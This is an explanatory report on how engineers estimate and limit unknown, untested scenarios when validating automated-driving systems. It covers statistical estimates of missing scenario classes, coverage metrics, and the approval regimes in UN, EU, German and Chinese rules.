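A safety argument can only use results from scenarios that somebody thought to test. The PEGASUS partners could not guarantee that their list was complete, but it may be possible to estimate how much is missing. Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species they have not yet seen, and several groups have adapted these methods to traffic.

### Known or unknown, safe or unsafe

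ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, sorts scenarios by whether anybody has identified them and whether the system handles them safely. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes the standard's aim as making suppliers explore and test enough to reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | In tests, the car stops behind a jam in light rain | In simulation, the car brakes too late for a stationary jam in heavy rain |
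| Unknown | Nobody has considered a jam that ends with a car transporter, but the car would stop | Nobody has considered a jam that ends with an empty timber truck, and the car would hit it |

Engineers discover unknown scenarios through exploration and repair the system to make unsafe ones safe. Because a scenario's safety depends on the software, an update can make it unsafe even though nothing has changed on the road.

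Unknown unsafe scenarios can also occur within the catalogue's classes, as the timber truck does in "slower vehicle ahead". *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* reports that no known method can define an ODD completely, so engineers may disagree about whether a dangerous event shows a weakness in the system or lies outside its ODD.

### Six kinds of omission

Testers can miss a scenario in several ways, and running more tests from the same catalogue helps with only one of them:

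| What is missing | Example | Can more sampling inside the catalogue find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A class | Another vehicle overtakes within the ego vehicle's lane | No |
| A parameter | Ground clearance of the last vehicle in the jam | No |
| Part of a range | Rain of 40 mm/h, when the range ends at 10 | No |
| A combination | Heavy rain, a tight bend and a stationary jam, never recorded together | Yes, if the program can draw it |
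| A perception trigger | Condensation inside the camera housing | No |
| A recent change | Drivers cut in more closely because they expect automated cars to yield | No |

The missing class is a real example that experts pointed out at the workshop on the BASt motorway catalogue. More recordings could have revealed it too, but only if the software flagged events that fitted no class. Even a recording of the right event may not reveal a missing parameter. For example, a drone can film the timber truck from above without recording how much space is under it.

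A program can produce combinations of parameter values that nobody has recorded if it draws each parameter independently, but not if it reuses complete sets of recorded values. Neurohr and colleagues warn that testers may also lose rare critical combinations before sampling begins, when they reduce continuous ranges to a few values.

Perception triggers are the hardest to list. In Tech Brew (2026), Ed Olson, head of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. The six-layer model covers the person, the ball and the sunlight, but it leaves out anything that exists only from one road user's position, such as the pattern of reflections reaching the camera. Condensation on a sensor has no layer either, because the model describes the car's surroundings and not its sensors.

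*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) criticises earlier methods for doing little to discover new factors. In one method it reviews, experts draw a network of triggering conditions and their effects, and data supply the probabilities. More data can improve these probabilities but will not add a condition the experts left out.

### Completing the sticker album

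In Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, the question of when to stop collecting data becomes a coupon collector's problem. This is the problem of someone who buys football stickers one at a time and wants to know how many it will take to complete the album. If sticker *i* turns up with probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and there are *N* different stickers, the expected number of purchases is

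$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - e^{-p_i x}\right)\right) dx$$

Nobody knows how many types of traffic scenario exist. Hauer and colleagues therefore add one hypothetical undiscovered type with an assumed probability and scale down the probabilities of the known types. A program then draws scenarios at random until it has found every type, and repeats this many times. *S* is the number of draws within which 99% of these runs finish. If the real data contain more than *S* scenarios and none is of an unknown type, they consider the list complete for types at least as frequent as the hypothetical one.

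Their main example is an invented set of 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. The last column below shows when the chance of missing the hypothetical type falls to 1%, based on a simpler calculation that covers only that type.

| Frequency of the undiscovered type | Scenarios needed, according to Hauer and colleagues | Simple calculation, ln(100)/*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,594 | 4,605 |
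| 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 | 46,052 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 | 460,517 |

The 50,000 scenarios are therefore enough to exclude an undiscovered type that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios, but not one that is ten times rarer. The simple calculation works because every known type in this set is far more common than the undiscovered one, so the program nearly always finds the known types first. The last published value is about 11% higher than this calculation predicts. It looks like an error, because two other distributions in the same experiment give values close to 460,000, but it does not affect the conclusion.

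The simple calculation fails when some known types are also very rare. In an invented city distribution with 15 such types, the program needed 63,862 scenarios to find every type, even though the undiscovered type again had a frequency of one in 10,000.

Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with a probability of 99%, no undiscovered type of this frequency exists. Strictly, the calculation shows only that the data would have revealed such a type with a probability of 99% if it existed. It also does not rule out rarer types, and one in 10,000 is not very rare on a motorway. The BASt software found more than 600,000 base scenarios in 44,500 km of driving, or about 1,350 an hour at 100 km/h, so a car would meet a one-in-10,000 type about every seven hours.

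The method also assumes that the recordings are independent and come from the right places. Hauer and colleagues note that more data from the flatlands are unlikely to reveal scenarios common in the mountains.

### Counting the classes seen once

Hauer's method considers undiscovered types one at a time, but thousands of very rare types could together make up a large share of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate addresses this total share. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to the work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing on breaking the Enigma cipher during the Second World War. If *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of classes that occur exactly once in *N* recordings, the estimated probability that the next recording belongs to a new class is

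$$\hat M = \frac{n_1}{N}$$

If 50 classes each occur only once in 10,000 recordings, the estimated probability that the next recording belongs to a class not yet seen is 0.5%. To see why, suppose an engineer removes one recording at random and checks whether its class still occurs among the other 9,999. The class is missing only if the removed recording was its sole example, which is true of 50 of the 10,000 recordings. The next recording on the road is compared with 10,000 others instead of 9,999, so the probability that its class is missing is almost the same.

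*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate from situations absent from the data to those with too few examples for a machine-learning system to handle reliably. Good's formulas allow a simple version. If another 30 classes occur exactly twice, the estimated probability that the next recording belongs to a class seen at most once is (50 + 2 × 30)/10,000, or 1.1%. This figure is more useful than the 0.5% to an engineer who needs more than one example per class.

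To check the estimate, engineers can freeze the catalogue and collect a new, independent sample of recordings. If 50 of 10,000 recordings fit no class, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 0.63% of traffic lies outside the catalogue. If all 10,000 fit, the bound is 0.03%, which would still mean an event outside the catalogue about every two and a half hours on the motorway.

### Frequency, harm and the size of a class

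The 0.5% could consist of motorhomes and horseboxes that the car treats like any other truck, or of vehicles that its sensors cannot detect. Good–Turing gives the same estimate in both cases because it depends only on how often new classes occur. Testers can estimate harm more directly by counting only new kinds of failure, but these are much rarer. If unknown scenarios may cause at most one crash in 100 million hours, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this limit would take about 300 million hours without such a crash. At 100 km/h that is 30 billion km, almost five times the distance that PEGASUS considered impossible to drive.

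The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide traffic into classes. With the nine PEGASUS collision classes, 10,000 recordings of collision courses would probably contain every class many times, and the estimate would be zero. If every exact combination of speeds and distances were a separate class, each of the same 10,000 recordings would be the only one in its class, and the estimate would be 100%.

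A good class for this purpose is one in which a single remedy works for every member. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest a definition of this kind, in which a failure is new if the existing remedies would not deal with it. A van and a bridge pier that hide a traffic jam would then belong together if the car can handle both by slowing down when it cannot see far ahead. Because these classes depend on the software, engineers have to review them when it changes.

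Counting the same event repeatedly makes the estimate too low. Suppose a drone films one strange manoeuvre and the software records it from the viewpoints of three nearby cars. Its class then has three recordings and no longer counts as seen once, although the event happened only once. In highD, an average of 27 vehicles were in view at the same time, so engineers would have to group recordings by event before counting.

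### Deciding when to stop

Engineers tend to check an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it looks good, which may be during a lucky run. This makes the usual confidence bounds unreliable, because they are valid only at a time fixed in advance. Li and colleagues developed a bound for AI systems such as coding agents that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

Their method works like a bet against the claim that new failures are still common, for example that at least one test in 1,000 would reveal a new kind of failure. At the highest permitted bet, the stake grows by 0.1% with every test that reveals none. If the claim is true, the stake cannot grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 times its initial value is at most 5%. About 3,000 tests in a row without a new failure would multiply the stake by 20, so the developer could then reject the claim. At this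 bet size, one new failure would destroy almost the entire stake, so the algorithm averages over many bet sizes and starting times.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of real sessions with coding agents. Its bounds were lower than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and lower even than an uncorrected bound meant for a single check. They also extended the method to tests drawn from a different distribution than real use. The extension would help testers of the highway chauffeur who deliberately include more difficult approaches to a jam, provided they know how the two distributions differ.

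JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), from a German reliability consultancy, takes the order of discoveries into account. In the research project Real Driving Validation, JHP treated each new scenario during a measurement campaign as an event on a timeline and fitted a Crow-AMSAA model, which reliability engineers use to track how a product matures during testing. In this model, the expected number of discoveries after *t* hours is *at*<sup>b</sup>, and the current rate of discovery is

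$$r(t) = a\,b\,t^{\,b-1}$$

When *b* is less than 1, discoveries become less frequent as the campaign continues. In a hypothetical campaign with *b* = 0.5 and 200 new scenarios in the first 1,000 hours, the discovery rate at 1,000 hours is one new scenario every ten hours. To reduce it to one every 100 hours, the campaign would have to last 100,000 hours.

JHP describes the result as an estimate of the "unknown risk", but the model estimates only the rate at which unknown scenarios occur. To estimate the risk, engineers would also need to know how often such scenarios end in a crash and how severe the crashes are. The forecast also depends on the campaign continuing under the same conditions. If the cars cover the same motorways every day, the rate of discovery falls because few unseen scenarios remain on those roads, and it may jump when the cars move to another region.

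### When there are too many rare cases to fix

Even a good estimate of what is missing does not show whether more driving will find it. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), the self-driving car safety researcher Philip Koopman warned that rare events might be too numerous to deal with by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when its many rare events together account for a large share of the total.

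In slides from later that year, Koopman (2018) compared two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car's surprises come in 100 types and the second's in 100,000. Both cars drive a billion miles, and engineers fix every type they see. The table adds to Koopman's example the expected number of types seen once and the resulting Good–Turing estimate, assuming surprises occur independently.

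| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between surprises of one type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types seen | Almost certainly all | About 1,000 |
| Types seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new type | About 0% | About 99% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Usually no surprises left | 1.01 million miles |

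After a billion miles and a thousand repairs, the second car is only 1% better. Its surprise rate during the test was the same as the first car's, so engineers could not detect the problem from the rate alone, but they could from the number of surprise types seen only once. If nearly every surprise is of a new type, fixing them one at a time is a poor way to make the car safer.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide, and the example does not show which of the two cars is more realistic. He is more definite in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which argues that companies have found too many edge cases to catch them all. Many are unusual only in how they combine ordinary things. Any reasonable set of training data would include people, poles and stop signs, but a person may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a construction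 worker may hold a stop sign on a loose pole. The car should stop and then drive on in the first case, but wait for the worker to turn the sign in the second.

Koopman also doubts that engineers can always fix the cases they find. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which a network learns to drive directly from sensor data, makes bad behaviour hard to remove with more training. The assumption that engineers fix every known type may therefore be too optimistic even for the first car.

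### Causes, test drives and monitoring

The best reply to the heavy-tail argument is to fix causes instead of single events, as in VVM's criticality analysis. For example, a car that slows down whenever it cannot see far ahead does not need a separate fix for every van, pier and hedge that can hide a traffic jam. If the 100,000 types in the example came from 100 causes, with 1,000 types each, each cause would produce a surprise every 100 million miles, and the second car would be in the same position as the first.

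This works only if the remedy for a cause deals with all the types that share it, including those nobody has seen. That seems realistic for blocked views, where geometry determines how fast the car may drive. It is less convincing for learned perception, since a network may miss a timber truck and a person in a yellow raincoat for unrelated reasons, so adding images of raincoats would not help with the truck. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

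Test drives outside the catalogue can find missing classes and ranges without anyone having to imagine them. But at one unsafe surprise per million miles, a million-mile test campaign would find only about one. Such drives are more useful for finding ordinary events that fit no class, which occur far more often. Neurohr and colleagues add that experts have to argue why the chosen locations represent the ODD, because the recordings cannot show this.

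Monitoring cars in service covers much more distance and is the only one of these replies that directly addresses a changing world. For this reason, Neurohr and colleagues consider constant monitoring and a process for updating the scenarios unavoidable. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 10,000 motorway miles a year would cover a billion miles annually. In Koopman's second example, the fleet would meet only 1% of the surprise types each year, but the thousand or so surprises would be enough to estimate their total rate to within about 3%. Monitoring can therefore show whether the remaining risk is acceptable even when it cannot produce a complete list of surprise types. However, the cars have to detect and report the surprises, and road users are exposed to them in the meantime.

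According to Koopman, the industry currently uses remote assistants, people who help a car from a control centre, for cases its software cannot handle. He estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex situation. At motorway speed, the highway chauffeur may have ten seconds before it reaches the tail of the jam, so it has to reduce the danger itself before anyone can help. It also has to detect that it needs help, which is difficult because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

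### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures express how much of a list or data set the engineers have dealt with, usually as a percentage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes four measures for scenario databases. One checks whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of an ODD. The other three check whether the scenario classes account for everything relevant in the recordings.

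To compare a database with the ODD, engineers attach tags to scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle in the left lane". For *T* tags and *K* scenario classes, the coverage is

$$q(n) = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\min(n, N_{ij})}{n}$$

where *N*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of scenarios of class *j* with tag *i*, and *n* is the number required. Examples beyond *n* don't count, so a thousand cut-ins by cars cannot make up for having none by trucks.

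De Gelder and colleagues applied the measures to the highD motorway recordings. They treated each of nearly 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten classes, including cut-ins and approaches to a slower vehicle. They used 18 tags for the types, positions and movements of vehicles. Every combination of class and tag had at least ten examples, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10.

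None of the 18 tags concerned the weather. The highD recordings contain only dry, sunny days, so adding a tag for rain would reduce the coverage to 18/19, or about 95%, which is still high for a database with no wet roads. The measure also counts each tag separately, so a database could reach 100% if it contained approaches to a jam in rain and others in the dark, but none on a rainy night.

The time-based measure is the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario. It was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle matched any of the ten class descriptions. Adding a class for driving without a vehicle ahead would raise the share to 100% without new recordings. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two very general classes, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also reach 100%.

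The actor-based measure, the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario, is harder to satisfy with general labels. Coverage was complete only for vehicles in the same lane and up to 10 m ahead. At 15 m, some vehicles were not covered, especially in traffic jams, where the vehicle in front of the one ahead can also be close. Coverage fell substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or traffic behind. Vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any scenario class. A stricter version of the measure, which also includes the share of time each nearby vehicle plays such a part, gave similar or slightly lower results.

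### Traffic scenes as graphs

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* represents the arrangement of vehicles in a scene as a graph. Each node is a road user, and the links show whether one is ahead of, behind or beside another, or driving in the opposite direction. Software then searches real and simulated scenes for 18 archetypes, which are small patterns such as a cut-in or a row of vehicles.

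The experiment used 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a collection recorded in six American cities, and 2,050 scenes from the simulator CARLA. Across both, the archetypes covered 62% of the nodes. The comparison between the two sources is more informative than this overall figure:

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
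| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle follows another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

A tester who relied on these simulations would hardly ever test the first pattern. The speeds and distances within each pattern also differed, as did the combinations of patterns in a scene. A database can therefore contain an example of every archetype and still represent real traffic poorly. A script generated the simulated scenes by varying traffic at random, so the gaps are weaknesses of this set of simulations and not necessarily of CARLA itself.

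The framework has a second method that needs no list of archetypes. A neural network turns each graph into a vector, and scenes with similar vectors count as similar. Engineers can use the distances between vectors to look for near duplicates or unusual scenes. During training, the network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of a scene. Each copy has slightly different speeds and distances, and each link has a 10% chance of being removed. A network trained this way may give nearly the same vector to scenes with and without a car close behind the ego vehicle, even though that car could hit the ego vehicle if it braked hard for a traffic jam.

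### What 100% would mean

A useful coverage measure should give a percentage, and it should be possible to reach 100% in practice. De Gelder and colleagues take these requirements from earlier work on testing robots. The requirements exclude measures such as test kilometres and the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total. But to meet the requirements, engineers have to measure coverage against a finite list or data set of their own choosing, so a triggering condition missing from both the list and the data cannot lower the score.

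Full coverage of a catalogue would still rule out some serious gaps. It could show that every class has enough examples in every listed condition and that every nearby vehicle in the recordings has a role. Even with full coverage, the car might fail the tests, or fail at untested values between them. False detections, such as an ordinary lane change labelled as a cut-in, can also raise the coverage score. De Gelder and colleagues leave it to future work to decide how much coverage is sufficient, and in 2026 Shinde and colleagues also describe this as an open research question.

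Coverage also differs from completeness, which de Gelder and colleagues define as whether the data include all relevant details. Data from a test car with only forward-facing sensors might include a thousand approaches to a traffic jam in rain but would omit the cars behind the test car. The tags for rain and jams would have full coverage, but testers would lack the information they need to judge whether hard braking is safe.

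Finally, the ODD may differ from the target operational domain, which is ISO 34503's term for the conditions in which customers use the car. If the ODD is limited to 10 mm of rain per hour, tests that cover it completely will still not include a motorway cloudburst of 40 mm per hour.

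## Using scenario evidence for vehicle approval

In Europe, an approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, must accept a manufacturer's safety argument before the manufacturer can sell a car with a highway chauffeur. Approving brakes or headlights is fairly simple, because the rules specify a test that the part passes or fails. For automated driving, authorities increasingly ask for a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to come to market.

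The authority examines this argument itself or appoints a testing organisation, known as a "technical service", to do so. For the traffic jam, the assessors might ask why the logical scenario's rainfall range stops at 10 mm per hour, how the manufacturer validated the simulated radar, and what happened in the runs that ended in a collision. They can also pick a few approaches to the jam and watch the car drive them on a proving ground. The rules differ mainly in how far they let the manufacturer choose the scenarios.

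### What reached the ISO standards

PEGASUS's best documented link to a standard is to OpenSCENARIO, the file format that a project partner promoted and ASAM took over. The project's link to the ISO 34500 series on test scenarios is weaker.

ISO 34502, published in 2022 under Japanese leadership, describes a process for evaluating safety with scenarios. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes it as guidance for product development that applies to limited-access highways. The standard does not cover misuse or the human-machine interface. A manufacturer can use it to examine how the chauffeur system brakes for a traffic jam, but not whether a driver reading a newspaper understands a request to take over.

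Under the Japanese approach, an automated car should not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A cut-in is foreseeable if its speeds and distances lie within the range that people produce in real traffic, and a collision is preventable if a competent and careful driver would avoid it. The system has to avoid a collision in every cut-in that meets both conditions.

Someone still has to decide what counts as "foreseeable". The corrected highD count suggests that a cut-in occurs about every 27 km. If the foreseeable range leaves out the rarest 1% of cut-ins, a car will meet an excluded one roughly every 2,700 km.

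ISO 34504 (2024) covers how to sort scenarios into categories and label them with tags, such as "rain" or "vehicle ahead in the same lane". This helps people find the same events in two databases, but the standard does not make any particular scenario compulsory.

ISO 34505 (2025) covers how to turn a collection of scenarios into a set of tests. The Chinese outlet 天天值得买 (2026), in *我国牵头制定！这一自动驾驶新国际标准正式发布*, reports that the standard specifies how to rate a scenario's exposure, complexity and danger, a general method for generating test cases, and the features that a test case must have. For example, stationary traffic just past a wet bend would score low on exposure and high on danger, and a tester who left it out because it is rare would have to justify that decision.

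| Standard | What it provides | Link to PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSCENARIO | File format for scenarios | Documented: promoted within the project |
| ISO 34502 | Evaluation process for motorways | Likeness; its closer relative is Japan's SAKURA project |
| ISO 34504 | Categories and tags | Likeness |
| ISO 34505 | Ratings and test case generation | Likeness; Chinese and German experts led the work together |

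PEGASUS could plausibly have influenced ISO 34505, since Germans led the work on the standard and both rate scenarios by exposure before turning them into test specifications. But hazard analysts in the car industry were rating scenarios by exposure long before PEGASUS, so the similarity alone is weak evidence of influence.

### The competent driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 was the first binding international rule for Level 3 cars. The original text, which MarkLines reproduces, allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. An amendment of June 2022, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. The regulation now covers most of what the PEGASUS highway chauffeur does.

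Before the technical service selects values for the six groups of tests, the manufacturer declares the system's limits and, as Tenbrock and colleagues explain, defines combinations of values inside and outside them, including some in which the car is not expected to avoid a collision. The pass criteria apply to every combination within the limits, not only those tested, so a manufacturer cannot use passes at 55 and 60 km/h to excuse a failure at 57 km/h.

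The regulation uses a model of a competent human driver to decide which collisions an automated car has to avoid. The model's figures come largely from Japanese research. Suppose the automated car is driving at 60 km/h, and a car travelling at 40 km/h in the next lane starts to move over in front of it. The model driver recognises a possible cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its own lane. The driver then needs 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

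With a speed difference Δ*v* of 5.6 m/s and full braking *a*, the driver avoids a collision if the gap at the moment of recognition is at least

$$d = \Delta v\,(0.4 + 0.75 + 0.6) - \frac{a \cdot 0.6^2}{6} + \frac{(\Delta v - 0.3a)^2}{2a}$$

| Phase | Duration | Gap shrinks by |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
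| Full braking until speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

A cut-in at 12 m is therefore preventable and one at 8 m is not. The model also assumes that the driver sees no danger until the time to collision is below two seconds. At 10 m it is 1.8 seconds, so the condition makes no difference here.

The regulation has a separate, stricter clause for the system. Lexploria's copy of the original text shows two of its conditions: the other car keeps its lower speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system then has to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

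$$\frac{\Delta v}{2 \cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. This corresponds to a reaction in 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². In the example the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m.

The two distances refer to different moments. If 0.72 seconds pass between them, the gap shrinks by 4.0 m, so the model driver's 10 m corresponds to 6.0 m at the tyre's reference point. Between 4.5 and 6.0 m, the system must avoid collisions that the model driver would not, which is sensible because a machine reacts faster.

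The clause also leads to a different result from PEGASUS. In the project's four-stage assessment, a chauffeur could pass despite hitting a car that cut in 5 m ahead at the same speed difference, because the other driver caused the danger. Under the clause, the chauffeur would fail on a dry road if the 5 m refer to the regulation's reference point. On the wet motorway, where it can brake at only 3.9 m/s², it would need 5.9 m even if it reacted in 0.35 seconds. Neither the driver model nor the clause's 6 m/s² allows for such a surface, so a manufacturer that permits use on wet roads has to limit the speed difference when the chauffeur passes slower traffic.

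*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, notes that the regulation now offers two driver models for three kinds of motorway event. Neither is a neutral measure of human ability. When researchers applied both to 38 real near-crashes after cut-ins, the models behaved rather differently from the drivers involved, and one generally braked later than they had. A benchmark model that brakes too late classifies some preventable collisions as unpreventable, which lowers the standard the automated system must meet.

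After sale, the manufacturer has to monitor safety-relevant incidents involving the activated system and report critical ones to the authority.

### The European rule for cars without drivers

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that need no driver, in three uses: trips within a predefined area, trips along a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. It does not cover the highway chauffeur, since Level 3 cars follow UN Regulation 157. It would cover a driverless truck travelling by motorway between two depots, which would have to cope with the same traffic jam.

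Manufacturers must document how they selected nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Approaching a slow-moving traffic jam in ordinary conditions is a nominal scenario. The same approach is critical if low sun blinds the camera, and a failure scenario if the radar breaks down. All manufacturers start from the traffic scenarios and parameters in an annex that are relevant to their system's ODD, and add any others the system requires.

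The regulation calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher than that of manual driving in comparable services and situations. This standard is slightly weaker than the positive balance of risk that the German ethics commission wanted, since a system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass. The regulation gives an indicative target of 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, so before approval the target can only guide the safety argument.

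Until 2026, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year under this scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for the removal of that limit, starting with valet parking. It also adds a fixed list of 17 test scenarios in seven groups, including giving way at a junction, a covered sensor and a lost radio connection. The manufacturer selects the scenarios that fit the ODD. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios.

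In one of the tests, testers put an obstacle in up to eight places, including the first metre of a downward ramp and the far side of a curve. In another, they put objects at random positions in the car's path, choosing ones that are hard for its particular sensors to detect, such as those with a uniform surface or little contrast with the background. PEGASUS never tested sensors separately in this way.

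The test obstacle is a weak point because the manufacturer specifies its size. It is the size of the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that overlooks small children could therefore, in principle, be tested with a larger object. The separate duty to avoid all collisions in the direction of travel should prevent this, but only if the authority questions the manufacturer's choice.

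The parking feature may drive at no more than 30 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay stops in about 10 m, so requiring it to avoid every collision ahead is far more realistic than on a motorway. Manufacturers must also collect in-service data on vehicles approved under the regulation and report evidence of safety performance to the authorities.

### Germany's additional approval of the route

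The EU regulation explicitly lets countries regulate where driverless vehicles may operate. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* describes the resulting national rules as a patchwork. Under Germany's 2022 ordinance, which implements a 2021 change to the Road Traffic Act, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the vehicle's operating permit, and the authority responsible under state law separately approves the operating area.

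This arrangement makes scenario selection more concrete. A manufacturer applying to run a shuttle in one district can survey its junctions, and the authorities can check the selection against them. However, evidence from one town may not apply to another. German law also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data when a human supervisor intervenes, when the vehicle swerves unexpectedly, and after accidents and near-accidents. Recordings of near-accidents are especially useful for filling a scenario database, because near-accidents are much more common than crashes.

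### The global rules of June 2026 and China's standard

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the same requirements for self-driving cars in two legal forms. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), countries in a 1958 agreement will recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China take part through a 1998 agreement, which does not require members to recognise each other's approvals.

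The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which means at least 13. Otherwise, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules contain few fixed tests. A co-chair of the drafting group, whose report appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios but must justify them. Under the provisions quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, it must describe how it finds and generates nominal, critical and failure situations, and state the metrics and targets it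 uses to establish "reasonable" coverage of the ODD and its boundaries. Assessors then judge whether simulation, track tests and road tests together cover enough.

Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, is right in its main point that a large number of simulations is not enough unless the manufacturer can explain what they cover. Its conclusion that test kilometres are not evidence goes too far, since road tests are one of the three required sources. The rules do not set a common coverage target, so two companies could both report 100% measured against lists of very different detail. A guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) dates to 13 November, is meant to make authorities apply the requirements more uniformly.

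The approval system includes monitoring after sale. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the draft's main duties, which are for manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences and for vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

China has taken a more prescriptive approach. In August 2026, its industry ministry announced a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must test in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that the standard matches the core of the global rules but adds standardised test scenarios.

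| Rule | Who chooses the scenarios | Fixed list | After sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Manufacturer sets limits; technical service picks values | Six groups of tests | Reports of critical incidents |
| EU 2022/1426, as amended | Manufacturer, within a framework set by the annexes | Traffic scenarios; 17 further ones for parking | Monitoring and reports of in-service safety |
| UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart | Manufacturer, with a justified method | No common list of concrete tests | Reports of critical and significant occurrences; data recording |
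| China's standard | Standard sets some; manufacturer tests more widely | Standardised scenarios | Safety assurance throughout the product's life |

### A city junction in the SUNRISE process

The SUNRISE framework shows what a manufacturer might do when it has to choose and justify its own scenarios. It has three blocks. In the scenario block, engineers create scenarios, put them into a standard format and store them in databases. In the environment block, they query the databases for suitable scenarios, choose parameter values, allocate each test to a simulator, a test track or a mixture of the two, and run it. In the safety argument block, they check coverage, judge the results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

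The VEDECOM researchers went through all three in *Safety Validation of Connected Autonomous Driving Systems in Urban Intersections*. Their car, a converted Renault Zoe, had no cameras, radar or lidar. It relied on a stored map, satellite positioning and radio messages from the junction, which gave the state of the traffic lights and the positions of other vehicles.

They first varied speeds, distances and message delays in simulation. They then took one demanding case from each of the five scenarios to the test track, where the real car responded to a real traffic light and to simulated vehicles. The collision on the track was therefore with a simulated vehicle.

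| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Light changes to red ahead | One red-light violation in simulation with a 3-second amber phase; none with 5 seconds |
| Light changes to green during braking | Car speeds up again as intended |
| Message about the red light arrives late | Harsher braking as the delay grows to 1 second; red-light violation at 2 seconds |
| Vehicle with priority appears late | Car stops |
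| Vehicle without priority suddenly pulls out | Collision in simulation and on the track |

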